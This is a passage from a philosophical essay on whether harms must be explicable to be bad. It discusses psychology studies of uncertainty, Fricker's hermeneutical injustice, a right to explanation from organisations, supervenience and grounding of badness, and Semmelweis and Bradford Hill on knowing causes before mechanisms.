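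Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that unexplained pain is worse, because both of the original groups had an explanation. One thought "she chose this for me" and the other thought "she chose something else, and the experimenters switched it". The groups differed in the content of their explanations, and those who thought they had found malice suffered more. They were mistaken, since the partner was only following the experimenters' script. Gray suggested in the Harvard Gazette (2008) that it would be useful for intended harms to hurt more and hold our attention, because an accident will probably not happen again, whereas an intended harm may be the first of many.

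The ratings could not have shown a change in *w*. If two people rate the same shock differently, the natural conclusion is that it felt different to them. If they rate it the same, the data can't show whether it was worse for one of them. Experiments can test whether ignorance makes people suffer more, but we need philosophical argument to decide whether it makes the same suffering worse.

### Uncertainty and explanation

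There is good evidence that one sort of ignorance, not knowing whether a harm is coming, makes people suffer more. De Berker and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, had 45 volunteers play a computer game in which they guessed whether there was a snake under each rock. Every snake brought a painful shock to the hand. The chance of a snake kept changing, so players had to keep learning which rocks were dangerous. They were most stressed when a shock was about as likely as not, and less stressed when they could be nearly sure one was coming.

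The players did not know whether they would get a shock, but they knew where the shocks came from and why shocks are unpleasant. The result therefore concerns prediction, and we can infer little from it about people who know what they are suffering but not why.

Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *Explaining Away*, propose that when an event matters to people and they don't understand it, they pay attention to it, react strongly, try to explain it, and get over it if they succeed. A student who fails a test after weeks of work and can't see why will keep going back to it, while one who never opened the book knows why he failed and soon stops thinking about it.

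Some of Wilson and Gilbert's evidence comes from a study by Wiggins and colleagues of people who took a genetic test for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness that appears in adulthood. Each of them had a parent with the disease. Wilson and Gilbert report that people who learned they had probably inherited the gene were upset at first, but a year later were back to their earlier level of well-being. People who got good news were also back to their earlier level by then. Those whose results were inconclusive were the worst off after a year.

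Surprisingly, an inconclusive result was harder to live with than bad news. But the people who received one, like the players looking for snakes, were uncertain about what would happen to them. They may have understood the disease as well as anyone else in the study.

Research on grief is more directly relevant. Wilson and Gilbert cite several studies in which people who found some meaning in a death recovered from it fastest. It is hard to tell whether the meaning or the recovery came first, since a widow who is already recovering may find it easier to see meaning in her loss.

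An experiment by Kross, Ayduk and Mischel avoids this problem, because the experimenters decided who would look for an explanation. They asked people to remember a time when someone had made them angry. Some relived it through their own eyes and others pictured it from a distance. Within each group, some wrote about what they had felt and others about why they had felt it. Only those who pictured it from a distance and wrote about why were noticeably less upset.

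Wilson and Gilbert use "explain" very broadly, to cover finding an event's causes, working out its consequences and fitting it into one's picture of oneself. This makes their theory hard to refute. They discuss people who lived near a noisy new highway and were no less annoyed by it 16 months after it opened than they had been after four. Wilson and Gilbert suggest that traffic noise is hard to get used to because it is varied and unpredictable. Yet the residents surely knew where the noise came from and why the trucks were there, so it seems odd to call the noise unexplained.

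The theory also predicts, surprisingly, that people enjoy good events for longer when they *don't* understand them, because explaining an event weakens our feelings about it. In one experiment, participants watched an uplifting film about a real football player and then read two equally happy accounts of his later life. Those who didn't know which account was true were in a better mood five minutes later than those who did. If this is right, ignorance seems to prolong strong feelings of every kind, including unexplained suffering. We wouldn't infer from the film experiment that a pleasure is better, minute for minute, because the person enjoying it is confused.

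The explanation doesn't have to be good, either. Experimenters gave people in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. All the cards carried the same vague phrases about a society that promoted random acts of kindness, but some put the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?" before them. The questions added no information, yet people who received those cards were less happy five minutes later than the others, presumably because the gift seemed to have an explanation.

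Bar-Anan, Wilson and Gilbert (2009), in *The feeling of uncertainty intensifies affective reactions*, separated the feeling of not knowing from actual ignorance. In four studies, people watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips while repeating phrases that suggested either certainty or uncertainty. Everyone had the same information about the clips. The researchers hypothesized that the feeling of not knowing alone would make the unpleasant clips more unpleasant and the pleasant ones more pleasant.

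These experiments involve mild feelings that last a few minutes, so they don't justify conclusions about years of chronic pain. But they fit what Nietzsche said about guilt. A patient may feel better after a confident but false diagnosis, and worse when a more honest doctor rejects it, although she understands her illness equally badly in both cases.

### Questions that death leaves unanswered

Ignorance may also be bad for a person apart from how it feels. Hofweber (2026), in *Ignorance and the Harm of Death*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, argues that one of the main harms of death is that we never find out the answers to questions we care about deeply. He accepts that death harms us by depriving us of the life we would have had, but thinks this describes nearly every harm and explains little about what is special about death. He says that what is special can't mainly be missed pleasures,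 such as the pizza he would have eaten next week.

Hofweber starts with parents whose child has gone missing. They suffer because they fear for the child and miss her, but also because they don't know what happened. Some parents feel a kind of relief when the police find a body. This is puzzling, because until then there was a small chance that the child was alive. Hofweber infers that not knowing must have caused the parents great suffering if relief from it could outweigh the loss of that chance.

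Hofweber considers two other explanations for the parents' suffering. The first is that they badly want to know and can't. Hofweber replies that a drug to remove this desire would only numb them to the real problem. He also doesn't think their relief is like the pleasure of getting something one wants. A man relieved at a child's death because it got him a new phone would be a monster, and these parents aren't. The second explanation is that they suffer because they can't help without knowledge. But a father whose daughter is on a spaceship to Mars would be tormented if her ship stopped transmitting, even if he knew he could do nothing.

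These examples don't exclude a third explanation, which is that the father's torment may come mostly from fear. He can't help his daughter, but he can imagine her suffocating, burning or drifting for months, and a definite answer would end most of these thoughts. To separate fear from ignorance, suppose he learns for certain that she is alive and happy, but that nobody will ever be able to tell him where she is or what she is doing. He would presumably still be sad, and curious for the rest of his life. But most of the torment would surely be gone, which suggests that most of it came from fear.

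Hofweber then turns to death, which prevents a woman from ever finding out whether her daughters grow up to live good lives, although she would have found out by living longer. He compares facing death to facing the fact that everyone else in one's life will go missing. Being unable to find out what happens could also explain why people mind the time after their death more than the time before their birth. We know a good deal about what happened to our parents before we were born, but not what will happen to our children after we die.

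Hofweber suggests that such ignorance harms us because a person's self is partly a story, and other people are characters in it. The woman's story continues after her death because her daughters are still in it. She will never know how it turns out. He treats this only as a guiding metaphor. He also agrees with Velleman that it would be better to die awake and in pain than to die asleep, because only someone who is awake can see her life as a whole before it ends.

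Hofweber distinguishes epistemic suffering, which a person feels, from epistemic harm, which she needn't feel. The dead woman doesn't suffer from not knowing, but he counts the missing knowledge as one of the goods that death takes away. On the counterfactual account, if an early death deprives her of 40 units of pleasure, friendship and all other goods, and finding out about her daughters would have been worth another 10, the death harms her by 50. An Epicurean will say that the dead can't lack knowledge or any other good. Everyone else can accept the addition and disagree about how much the knowledge would have been worth.

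Hofweber thinks the woman's unanswered questions are a large part of the harm. To test this, suppose that just before she dies at forty, a reliable prophet tells her everything that will ever happen to her daughters and to the human race. This might comfort her enormously, but it would still be terrible for her to die at forty. If so, either her questions were not such a large part of the harm, or she wanted to be there and see her daughters grow up, which is more than knowing the facts.

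The woman's ignorance is about her daughters. Even if she understood exactly why death is bad for her, she would lose just as much by dying. So Hofweber's argument is about a harm that consists in not knowing something, which is different from a harm that is worse because no one understands it.

### Harassment before it had a name

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker describes hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. A person suffers it when she can't make sense of an important part of her experience, or can't explain it to others, because people like her have had too little say in forming the concepts that everyone uses.

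Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, whose story she takes from a memoir by the American feminist Susan Brownmiller. Wood worked for eight years in the department of nuclear physics at Cornell University. A distinguished professor there kept brushing against her breasts while reaching for papers, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She began taking the stairs to avoid him. She developed pains in her back and neck, asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefits, the official asked why she had left. Wood was ashamed and didn't know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and the state turned down her claim.

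Wood then told her story to a group of women at Cornell, and they discovered that every one of them had been through something similar. In 1975 they were planning a public meeting on the subject and needed a term for the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but none covered the whole range of behaviour they had in mind. Someone suggested "harassment", and they agreed at once.

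Fricker points out that the professor lacked the concept too, so he may not have properly understood what he was doing to Wood. But this gap in understanding harmed only her, and even suited him. Fricker also distinguishes injustice from bad luck. Someone with an illness that no doctor can yet diagnose may also be unable to understand an important part of her life, but that need not be because anyone has kept her group from contributing to shared ideas. The families of thalidomide children before 1961 were mostly unlucky in this way.

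We might be tempted to conclude that what happened to Wood was bad, or as bad as it was, because nobody had a concept for it. But Fricker's account requires something else to have been bad already:

1. The lack of a concept harmed Wood because it stopped her from understanding and reporting something that she had a strong interest in understanding and reporting.
2. She had this interest because the professor's behaviour was already bad for her.
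3. The behaviour could not have been bad for her already if its badness depended on someone's having the concept.
4. Therefore the badness of the professor's behaviour did not depend on anyone's having the concept.

The second step is the important one. The experience of seeing a neighbour's left shoe has no name, and nobody suffers for the lack of one. The missing name mattered in Wood's case because, before 1975, she was using the stairs, had constant pains, and was about to lose a job she had held for eight years.

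The missing concept then harmed her a second time. It cost her the benefits and left her ashamed and alone with a problem that many other women shared. Either harm can occur without the other. A woman whose manager gropes her today still suffers the first harm, even if she knows what to call it and whom to report it to. And if Wood had resigned for a reason unrelated to harassment that she also had no words for when the official asked, she would have lost her benefits without having suffered what the professor did to her.

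Some philosophers doubt that Wood's understanding was as limited as Fricker suggests. Rebecca Mason argues in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) that people without power may understand their own experiences quite well even though the dominant language has no words for them. Gaile Pohlhaus added in 2012 that people with more power sometimes refuse to learn the concepts that others have worked out. If they are right, the official understood the harassment no better than Wood did, and she had a fair idea of what was wrong with it. That makes it even easier to believe that the harassment was bad before it had a name.

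Learning a new concept can also make someone feel worse. A secretary in 1970 might think of her manager's remarks as a tiresome part of office life. Ten years later, she reads about sexual harassment, becomes furious, and suffers more over the remarks than she did at the time. A philosopher who thinks that only feelings matter should say that learning the term did her some harm, unless it also helped her stop some mistreatment. Someone who thinks that we can be worse off without feeling it may instead say that she has finally noticed how badly off she was. Neither view requires that the remarks themselves became worse when she learned the term.

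### Being refused reasons

Sometimes the people who have an explanation won't give it. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that organisations with power over people often owe them an explanation of the rules behind a decision and of what justifies those rules. She appeals to an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. To look after themselves, people have to be able to plan around the decisions of employers, banks and public agencies beforehand and challenge them afterwards, and they can't do either if they have no idea how these organisations decide.

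Suppose a letting agency refuses to rent Nadia a flat because it has confused her with someone who owes rent. If it tells her so, she can correct the mistake. If the reason were instead that she earns too little, knowing this would let her look for somewhere cheaper. Without an explanation, she may apply for five more flats and lose them all to the same error. The agency's silence can therefore harm her more than the first refusal did. But losing the first flat is just as bad for her whether or not she knows the reason. An explanation gives her the chance to avoid further losses, and perhaps to get the flat after all.

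Karlan and Kugelberg's *No Right to an Explanation* denies that people have such a right in most cases. One reason to doubt the right is that other measures may protect the same interests. An auditor who checked the agency's files could correct Nadia's record without her hearing about it, and would also help tenants who are too busy or too ill to argue. Vredenburgh can reply that this makes Nadia depend on the auditor, when she also wants to be able to stand up for herself. That seems right, but how much it matters depends on the person, and some tenants would happily give up the explanations they are owed in return for a competent auditor.

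It may also be disrespectful to turn someone away and refuse to say why, even if the reason is good and knowing it would make no difference to her. This kind of respect seems to matter. But an agency that fails to show it may *wrong* Nadia without making her life worse, so this supports a duty to give reasons better than it supports a claim about harm.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) makes a related case about authority. He calls opacity a "legitimacy defect" in systems that rank what people say online or sort their applications. By legitimacy he means a widespread belief, among the people subject to power, that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. He cites Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept a decision against them if the authorities give reasons they can understand. Abiri argues that without reasons even an accurate decision looks arbitrary,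 whether the reasons are hidden by the system's complexity or by a company protecting its trade secrets.

He doesn't ask for an explanation of every decision. Where an explanation isn't feasible, he would accept published principles about what a system is supposed to do and a reliable way for people to have their cases reviewed. So a person might accept a refusal as legitimate while knowing very little about how the system reached it in her case.

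Abiri separates legitimacy from good results, and says that even a perfectly benevolent system could face a crisis of legitimacy. This separation makes it difficult to draw a conclusion about harm from his argument. If Nadia accepts the agency's decision because it sends her a clear and courteous letter, she may be less angry, but she could still be without a flat, and she may stop looking for a mistake that she could have corrected.

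## Whether badness must itself have an explanation

If a letting agency turns Nadia away because of a mix-up in its files, its refusal has an explanation even if nobody there ever finds the mistake. A harm can also have an explanation that nobody finds. People who say that badness must be explicable may mean that every bad outcome has a ground, a fact that makes it bad, or that somebody could say what the ground is. The same ambiguity arises about the history of a harm, since an event can explain why a person is badly off even if no one has traced the connection.

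### Joseph and the lottery

Pitcovski's theory of harm relies on explanations of this kind. He developed it because he thinks the counterfactual comparative account, which compares the victim's life with the one she would otherwise have had, often counts the wrong things. He imagines that a cruel army captures Joseph's town. Its commander, who reliably carries out his threats, tells the townspeople to leave one dead body outside the walls by midnight or face a lifetime of torture. They hold a fair lottery, and Joseph loses. They inject him with enough poison to kill an elephant, and it causes him the worst pain of his life before it kills him. Apart from that pain, how bad is Joseph's death for him?

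Suppose that Joseph's life up to the lottery contained 30 units of well-being, that the pain reduced this by 10, and that the years he lost would have contained another 40. His actual total is 30 − 10 = 20, and we want to conclude that his death harmed him by 40. To apply the counterfactual formula, we have to decide what would have happened if he hadn't died.

- Perhaps someone else would have lost the lottery. Joseph's life would then have contained 30 + 40 = 70 units, and the formula gives a harm of 70 − 20 = 50. This is 10 too many, because it includes the pain of the poison.
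- Perhaps he would have survived the poison. The town would then have had no body to show by midnight, and he would have been in for a lifetime of torture. If that is worth −100, his life would have contained 30 − 10 − 100 = −80 units, and the formula gives −80 − 20 = −100. His death comes out as a huge benefit.

Pitcovski thinks the first possibility is much closer to what actually happened, since a lottery can easily turn out differently, while hardly anything could save a man from that much poison. But neither possibility gives 40.

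Counting only what happens from the moment of death onwards gives the right answer for Joseph if someone else would have lost the lottery, but Pitcovski offers another case against it. Ina, a brilliant medical student, catches a disease by drinking from the wrong beer glass. The disease makes her miss the exams that would have made her the youngest doctor ever, and later it kills her. If she hadn't died, she would presumably never have caught the disease, so she would have passed the exams and enjoyed the rewards years later. The revised formula therefore counts those rewards among the things her death took from her, even though she had already lost them when she missed the exams.

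Pitcovski proposes counting only the good and bad states that obtain, or fail to obtain, *because* the event occurs. Joseph misses 40 units of life because he dies, but his death is not why he was in pain, so it harms him by 40. Ina misses her rewards because she is too ill to sit the exams.

"Because" covers more than causes here. If a man joins a cult against his mother's dearest wish, her wish is frustrated because he joined, but his joining doesn't *cause* the frustration the way a virus causes a fever. His joining is the frustration of her wish. If having one's wishes frustrated is bad in itself, he has harmed her, and on this account he has done so even if she never hears about the cult.

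A case involving Batman poses a problem for the account. Riddler is about to spray tear gas in Batman's left eye, which would cause 15 units of pain. The Joker could stop this by telling Riddler to leave Batman alone, but instead he stops it by spraying Batman's right eye, which causes 10. The attack spares Batman the greater pain, so it seems to benefit him. Pitcovski answers that we often explain why one thing happened *rather than* another. Batman is in pain rather than free of it because the Joker sprayed him rather than speaking to Riddler, and in that sense the Joker harmed him. The Joker also helped him in another sense, because spraying him rather than doing nothing is why he suffers 10 units of pain rather than 15.

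On this account, people choose which comparison to make, but whether something is a harm still doesn't depend on anyone understanding it. Pitcovski allows that what counts as an adequate explanation varies with context. We say that Beth's flowers died because Beth didn't water them, not because the Queen of England didn't, although either of them could have saved the flowers by watering them. But once we ask whether Batman is worse off because the Joker sprayed him rather than speaking up, the answer depends on what the gas did to Batman, and would be the same if nobody ever worked it out.

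Pitcovski's explanations end at states that are bad in themselves, such as Joseph's pain. He assumes that these states are bad, so we still have to ask what makes them bad.

### No difference in badness without some other difference

The usual argument that badness must rest on something starts by comparing cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for another act to match this one exactly in how much was stolen, how far customers trusted the manager, what he did with the money and everything that followed, and yet be right. The same goes for harm. If two women have pains that feel exactly alike, in lives otherwise exactly alike, one woman's pain can't be worse for her than the other's.

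Philosophers express this by saying that badness *supervenes* on other features, which means that outcomes can't differ in badness without differing in those features too. The strong version says that, necessarily, anything bad has some other property G such that, necessarily, everything with G is bad. With B for "is bad" and □ for "necessarily", this is

□∀x(Bx → ∃G(Gx ∧ □∀y(Gy → By))).

Without the second □, agony could be bad for everyone in one possible world and bad for no one in another that was otherwise the same. Henry Sidgwick thought that we have to accept an accidental element in physical facts, but that in matters of right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation".

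We can then argue for a ground:

1. Outcomes that are alike in every other respect can't differ in badness.
2. The best explanation of this is that an outcome is bad because of its other features.
3. Therefore every bad outcome has a ground.

The second step is essential because one property can supervene on another without being grounded in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo. Nothing can have this property, so two things can never differ in whether they have it, and thus can never differ in this way without also differing in how dusty they are. The property therefore supervenes on being dusty, although dustiness has nothing to do with it.

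Nick Zangwill gives a reason for the second step. He thinks that anyone who judges an act wrong is committed to its being wrong *because* of some other property it has, and that this commitment either is supervenience or explains it. The same seems true of harm. If a doctor said that a patient was in a terrible state, but that nothing about the patient's body, mind, life or prospects made it terrible, we wouldn't know what she meant.

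None of these steps requires anyone to understand the ground, which might even be too complex to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that supervenience allows the property shared by all wrong acts to be an infinitely long list of complete descriptions of possible worlds. Some philosophers deny that such a list would be a moral principle, since they expect principles to explain things and to be of some use to people. If they are right, badness might have no usable principles, but any particular victim's misfortune could still have a ground.

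### Why pain should make anything bad

When someone is in pain, we can usually say that her experience is bad because of how it feels. It is much harder to say why feeling that way makes an experience bad, and philosophers have given several answers. Their answers matter for harms whose badness nobody can explain.

Nagel's contented man with the mind of an infant may be a case of badness that has no explanation. Suppose careful people set aside all the goods he is missing and still think his condition is bad in itself for him, but none of them can say why.

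### Moral laws

One answer is that a law connects pain with badness. *A Tension in Some Non-Naturalistic Explanations of Moral Truths* (Van Doorn, 2023) describes a version set out by Gideon Rosen. It appeals to non-naturalists, who think that moral facts are a distinct kind of fact and can't be reduced to facts about nature or psychology. On this view, a particular pain is bad because of both how it feels and a general law that whatever feels like that is bad. Similarly, two planets attract each other because of their masses, the distance between them and the law of gravitation.

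Such a law can't just summarise its instances. If it held because this pain is bad, and that one, and so on, it would be circular to say that it also helps to make each of them bad. So the law must be more basic than its instances. Less basic laws may follow from more basic ones, but the most basic have no explanation at all.

If Nagel's man is badly off in himself, then there is a law about conditions like his that nobody has formulated, though someone might one day. But according to Rosen, non-naturalists must accept that a person could know all the natural facts, and know what badness is, without knowing the laws. If they accept that, they have little reason to deny that there could be a law nobody ever discovers.

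Many critics find it odd to make the badness of pain depend on a law. Van Doorn quotes Enoch's worry that a non-naturalist has to accept something like the claim that if human pain is bad and dog pain doesn't share its non-natural property, then dog pain isn't bad. Max Hayward thinks it would be misguided to change our minds about suffering for a reason like that. A non-naturalist can fairly reply that the property simply *is* badness, so a pain without it wouldn't be bad. But this doesn't quite remove the oddity, because the pain itself seems enough to explain what is so bad about a dog's pain.

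### A link with nothing behind it

Some non-naturalists therefore say that pain fully grounds its own badness without a law, and that there is no further reason why it does. Van Doorn argues that non-naturalists can't easily accept this, because they need laws to explain why badness supervenes on natural facts. If the natural facts were enough on their own to ground badness, it would be unclear why badness isn't just another natural fact.

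McPherson, in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, argues more generally that brute necessities count heavily against a theory. A brute necessity is a necessary connection between wholly different properties that nothing explains. The connection between scarlet and red is not brute, because being scarlet is one way of being red. But if pain and badness were wholly different properties, we would expect that a creature could be in pain without anything bad happening to it. Someone who says this is impossible, and that nothing explains why, is accepting a brute necessity.

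How much an unexplained link between pain and badness counts against a theory depends on the alternatives. Every explanation stops somewhere, and a theory that explains the link by moral laws leaves those laws unexplained. Vogelmann (2023), in *Robust Ethical Realism, Necessary Truths and the Miracle of Morality*, reports that Rosen escapes the problem by denying that moral truths are necessary in the strictest sense and giving them a weaker "normative" necessity. But then in some possible world, however remote, a lamb's broken leg hurts exactly as it does here and the pain isn't bad for the lamb, which is at least as hard to believe as an unexplained necessity.

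If links of this kind can be basic, there may be nothing more to discover about Nagel's man. "It is bad for an adult to live like that" might be the whole explanation. People's failure to find a deeper one would then be no evidence that they were wrong to think his condition bad, since nobody has a deeper explanation of why pain is bad either. But someone who thinks it is bad for people to be left-handed, and refuses to say why, could use the same defence. He could even respect supervenience by saying the same about everyone who is left-handed. So anyone who claims that something is bad for no further reason needs some independent ground for believing that it is bad.

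Massin would deny that pain and its badness are two things to link. He says that most philosophers think pain is always bad but don't define it as bad, much as they might think knowledge is always good without defining it as good. He argues against this that we don't experience a pain as painful and then also as bad. If he is right, asking why pain is bad is a bit like asking why widows have been married. But we can still ask why the physical condition of a burnt hand is bad for its owner and so amounts to a pain. Massin's answer also doesn't extend to Nagel's man, who isn't in pain.

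### An explanation beyond us

In *Value Realism and Metaphysical Mystery*, McGinn thinks that pain really is bad, whatever anyone thinks of it, but that we can't understand the connection between pain and its badness. We want to say that the badness is *in* the pain, but have no idea what "in" means here. He compares this with the relation between pain and the brain. We believe that pain depends on the firing of certain nerve fibres, but can't see how they could produce a feeling. Few people conclude from this that there are no feelings. McGinn says that "mystery is in the eye of the beholder", and thinks it would be just as rash to conclude that nothing is really bad.

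This is a good reply to someone who rejects objective badness merely because it is puzzling, but it is a weaker reason to believe in a hidden explanation. If the link between pain and badness were brute, we would also fail to find an explanation, so our failure doesn't favour McGinn's view over the view that there is none. The comparison with the brain doesn't settle the matter either, because some philosophers think the link between brain and mind is brute too. McGinn can say that such an intimate connection is unlikely to be a mere coincidence of two properties. But those who call the connection brute don't think it is a coincidence, since they say it couldn't have been otherwise.

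McGinn accepts a mystery about pain because he thinks each of us knows by introspection, and with certainty, that pain is bad. This limits how far his view supports belief in other inexplicable harms. Nobody knows by introspection that being contentedly brain-damaged is bad, since the man himself notices nothing wrong and everyone else is judging from outside. On McGinn's view, we shouldn't dismiss the idea that the man's condition is bad in itself just because we can't explain it, but we also lack the certainty that justified accepting the mystery about pain.

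### Two readings of "explicable"

If "explicable" means having a ground, then plausibly every bad outcome is explicable. Even then, it would be misleading to say that an outcome's badness depends on its being explicable. The lamb is badly off because its leg hurts, not because there is an explanation of why it is badly off.

Hewitt may have to reject even the claim about grounds. She thinks that the badness of an unpleasant experience is the quality we feel in it. Most philosophers hold that nothing can ground itself, so if she is right, this quality can't also be what makes the experience bad. She can still say that brain activity produces the quality. But if felt qualities are among the basic features of the world, as some philosophers believe, two situations could differ only in how much of this quality they contained, and so only in how bad they were. The badness would then have no ground,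 although we would know it well from experience. Error theorists reject the claim because they think that nothing is bad. Those who believe in moral laws can accept that every bad outcome has a ground, but they must add that the most basic laws about badness have none.

If "explicable" means that someone actually understands why the outcome is bad, the claim is false, because animals suffered long before anything on earth could wonder why suffering is bad. Whether someone always *could* understand is more controversial. The argument from supervenience does not show that someone could, because a ground can exist even if no mind could understand it. Wright's view that moral truth is superassertible requires only that a careful thinker could be justified in calling the outcome bad. So he could agree with McGinn that we will never understand why pain is bad, as long as we can recognize that it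 is bad.

Ideal-advisor theorists have more reason to resist, since on their theory a woman's fully informed self could always say what makes a harm bad for her, even if no actual person ever did. McGinn would reply that they have the order of explanation backwards, and that her informed self would want her to avoid pain because pain is already bad.

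## Whether we can know that something is harmful before we can say why

McGinn thinks each of us knows for certain that pain is bad, although nobody understands why. Other claims to know that something is harmful without an explanation are harder to assess. Claims about causes are a useful place to start, because we can check them by removing the supposed cause and counting how many people still get hurt.

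### Two maternity clinics in Vienna

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, and the day a woman arrived largely determined which one admitted her. From 1841, doctors and medical students staffed the First Clinic, and midwives and their pupils staffed the Second. Childbed fever, an infection that could kill a woman within days of giving birth, was much more common in the First.

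Ignaz Semmelweis, who worked in the First Clinic under Professor Johann Klein, tested several explanations. One was that a priest frightened the women by ringing a bell as he walked through the clinic on his way to the dying. Semmelweis asked him to stop ringing and take another route, but the death rate didn't change. Then his colleague Jacob Kolletschka cut a finger during an autopsy and died, and his body showed the same kind of damage as the dead women's. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students, who dissected corpses before examining patients, were carrying "cadaveric matters" to the women on their hands. In the late spring of 1847 he made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime before they entered the ward.

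| Deaths from childbed fever per 100 births | First Clinic | Second Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| 1846 | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| 1847 (washing began in late spring) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1848 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In 1848 the First Clinic had 45 deaths in 3,556 births, and the gap between the two clinics' death rates had disappeared. Other comparisons fit the same explanation. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* (Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson, 2025) reports that about 1% of mothers died in the decades before the hospital introduced routine autopsies, and more than 7% died in 1823, just after it introduced them. The two clinics also had similar death rates in the years when doctors and midwives worked in both.

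By the end of 1848, Semmelweis had good reason to believe that something on the doctors' hands was killing women and that chlorine stopped it. He couldn't say what it was or how it killed. We now know it was bacteria. People had seen microorganisms through lenses since the seventeenth century, but doctors thought they were a product of disease, not a cause.

Some women died because Semmelweis did not fully understand the cause of the fever. He at first suspected only corpses, so he had doctors wash when they came into the ward but not between patients. In the autumn of 1847 they examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb and then examined other women, who caught the fever and died. Semmelweis then realised that living patients could also be a source, and had doctors wash between patients as well.

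### Why his colleagues were not convinced

Semmelweis didn't publish his 1848 results until 1861, so other hospitals first heard the results that his supporter Ferdinand von Hebra announced in late 1847. The death rate over seven months of washing was then 3.04%. Lynøe and colleagues think that a mistake in counting births made the rate for the preceding five months look like 5.6% instead of 7.8%. Klein attributed the fall to natural variation, which was plausible, because without any washing the monthly rate had been 1.9% in February 1847 and 18.3% in April.

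Professor Levy in Copenhagen also suspected a chance fluctuation, and he objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails couldn't be enough to kill anyone. That would be a reasonable objection if the matter were a poison, but bacteria multiply, an answer Semmelweis couldn't give. Most doctors on the European continent blamed such diseases on miasma, or bad air, and thought that only women could get childbed fever, so his claim that Kolletschka had died of essentially the same illness made little sense to them. *Hempelian and Kuhnian approaches in the philosophy of medicine* explains his failure in a similar way, using Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, roughly the framework of theories that scientists in a field take for granted. It adds that in medicine this framework includes a way of classifying diseases.

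The British surgeon Joseph Lister had a much easier time about twenty years later. He sprayed antiseptic into the air above surgical wounds, and Lynøe and colleagues note that surgeons quickly accepted his results, although he had only 75 patients and compared them with past patients. This weaker evidence persuaded them because his method fit their existing belief that bad air caused disease, which was mostly wrong. Lister also had other advantages. Louis Pasteur had by then proposed that microorganisms cause disease, and a spray aimed at the air didn't suggest that surgeons had been killing their patients.

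To accept Semmelweis's finding, obstetricians had to believe that they had caused thousands of deaths and that midwives were safer. Lynøe and colleagues think that professional status and the premature publication did more than the missing mechanism to turn people against him. They suggest that he might have succeeded if he had recommended the washing as a "black box", without a theory, since many doctors who rejected his theory adopted the washing anyway. *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2022) argues that he was not the excellent reasoner most historians take him for, which makes the rejection less puzzling. Not everyone rejected him. An 1852 journal notice, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called his evidence that doctors could carry the disease between patients "overwhelming".

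Some of the later evidence is less clear than Semmelweis's admirers suggest. In 1854, after he had left and his successors had become lax about handwashing, the death rate in the First Clinic rose to 9.1%. But the rate among the midwives' patients also rose, to 6.2%, so careless doctors can't have been the whole explanation.

### Bradford Hill on plausibility

In a 1965 lecture, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill discussed how to judge whether one thing causes another when the mechanism is unknown. He listed nine things to consider, such as how strongly the two go together, whether different studies agree, and whether a larger dose has a larger effect. As *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes him, he didn't mean them as "hard and fast rules of evidence". Biological plausibility is on the list, but Hill said that we can't demand it, because what seems plausible depends on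 how much biologists know at the time. He recalled a nineteenth-century writer who thought it ridiculous for a passenger on an emigrant ship to blame his typhus on the vermin on other people's bodies, although we now know that lice spread typhus.

A little probability theory shows why Hill's position is sensible. Let H be the claim that something is harmful and N the fact that nobody knows of a mechanism. Then

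odds of H given N = odds of H before considering N × P(N if H is true) ÷ P(N if H is false).

If H is false, there is no mechanism to find, so the probability that we know of none is about 1. In 1847 biologists knew so little about infection that they would probably have known of no mechanism even if Semmelweis was right. If we put that probability at 0.95, even odds fall only to 0.95 to 1. But if scientists understand a process so well that the probability of their having missed a real mechanism is only 0.2, even odds fall to 1 to 5. These numbers are made up, but a missing mechanism counts against a claim only to the extent that we should have expected to find one.

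A plausible mechanism can also count for less than it seems to. Buis and van Roosmalen (2021), in *Turtles all the way down*, observe that many researchers describe a possible biological mechanism at length, assuming that having one reflects on the quality of their work. *Epidemiology and biological plausibility in assessing causality* argues that plausibility helps us judge whether an exposure causes a disease, but not whether a particular study of the disease is sound, since a badly designed study can still reach a conclusion that makes biological sense.

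Hill still thought mechanisms mattered. *Protocol*, a plan for reviewing the evidence on face masks, describes how he responded to his own trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis. The results were positive, but he didn't think they established that the drug was effective, because there was evidence that the bacteria could become resistant to it. This evidence about the mechanism gave him reason to think that a real benefit might not last.

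### Illness blamed on electromagnetic fields

People can also be confidently wrong about a cause. Some people feel ill near mobile phones, phone masts or other sources of electromagnetic fields, and are convinced that the fields are responsible. Many say they react within minutes, which makes the claim easy to test. In a double-blind trial, a participant sits near a transmitter that is sometimes on and sometimes off, and neither she nor the experimenter dealing with her knows which. If the field makes her ill, she should feel worse when the transmitter is on.

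A 2012 review, *Idiopathic environmental intolerance attributed to electromagnetic fields (IEI-EMF)*, found 35 experiments on the condition, with between 1 and 100 sensitive participants each. The 2025 article *Electrohypersensitivity* describes a more recent review of 40 trials. Under blind conditions, people who considered themselves sensitive did no better than guessing at telling when they were near an active source, and their symptoms were no different from those of control groups.

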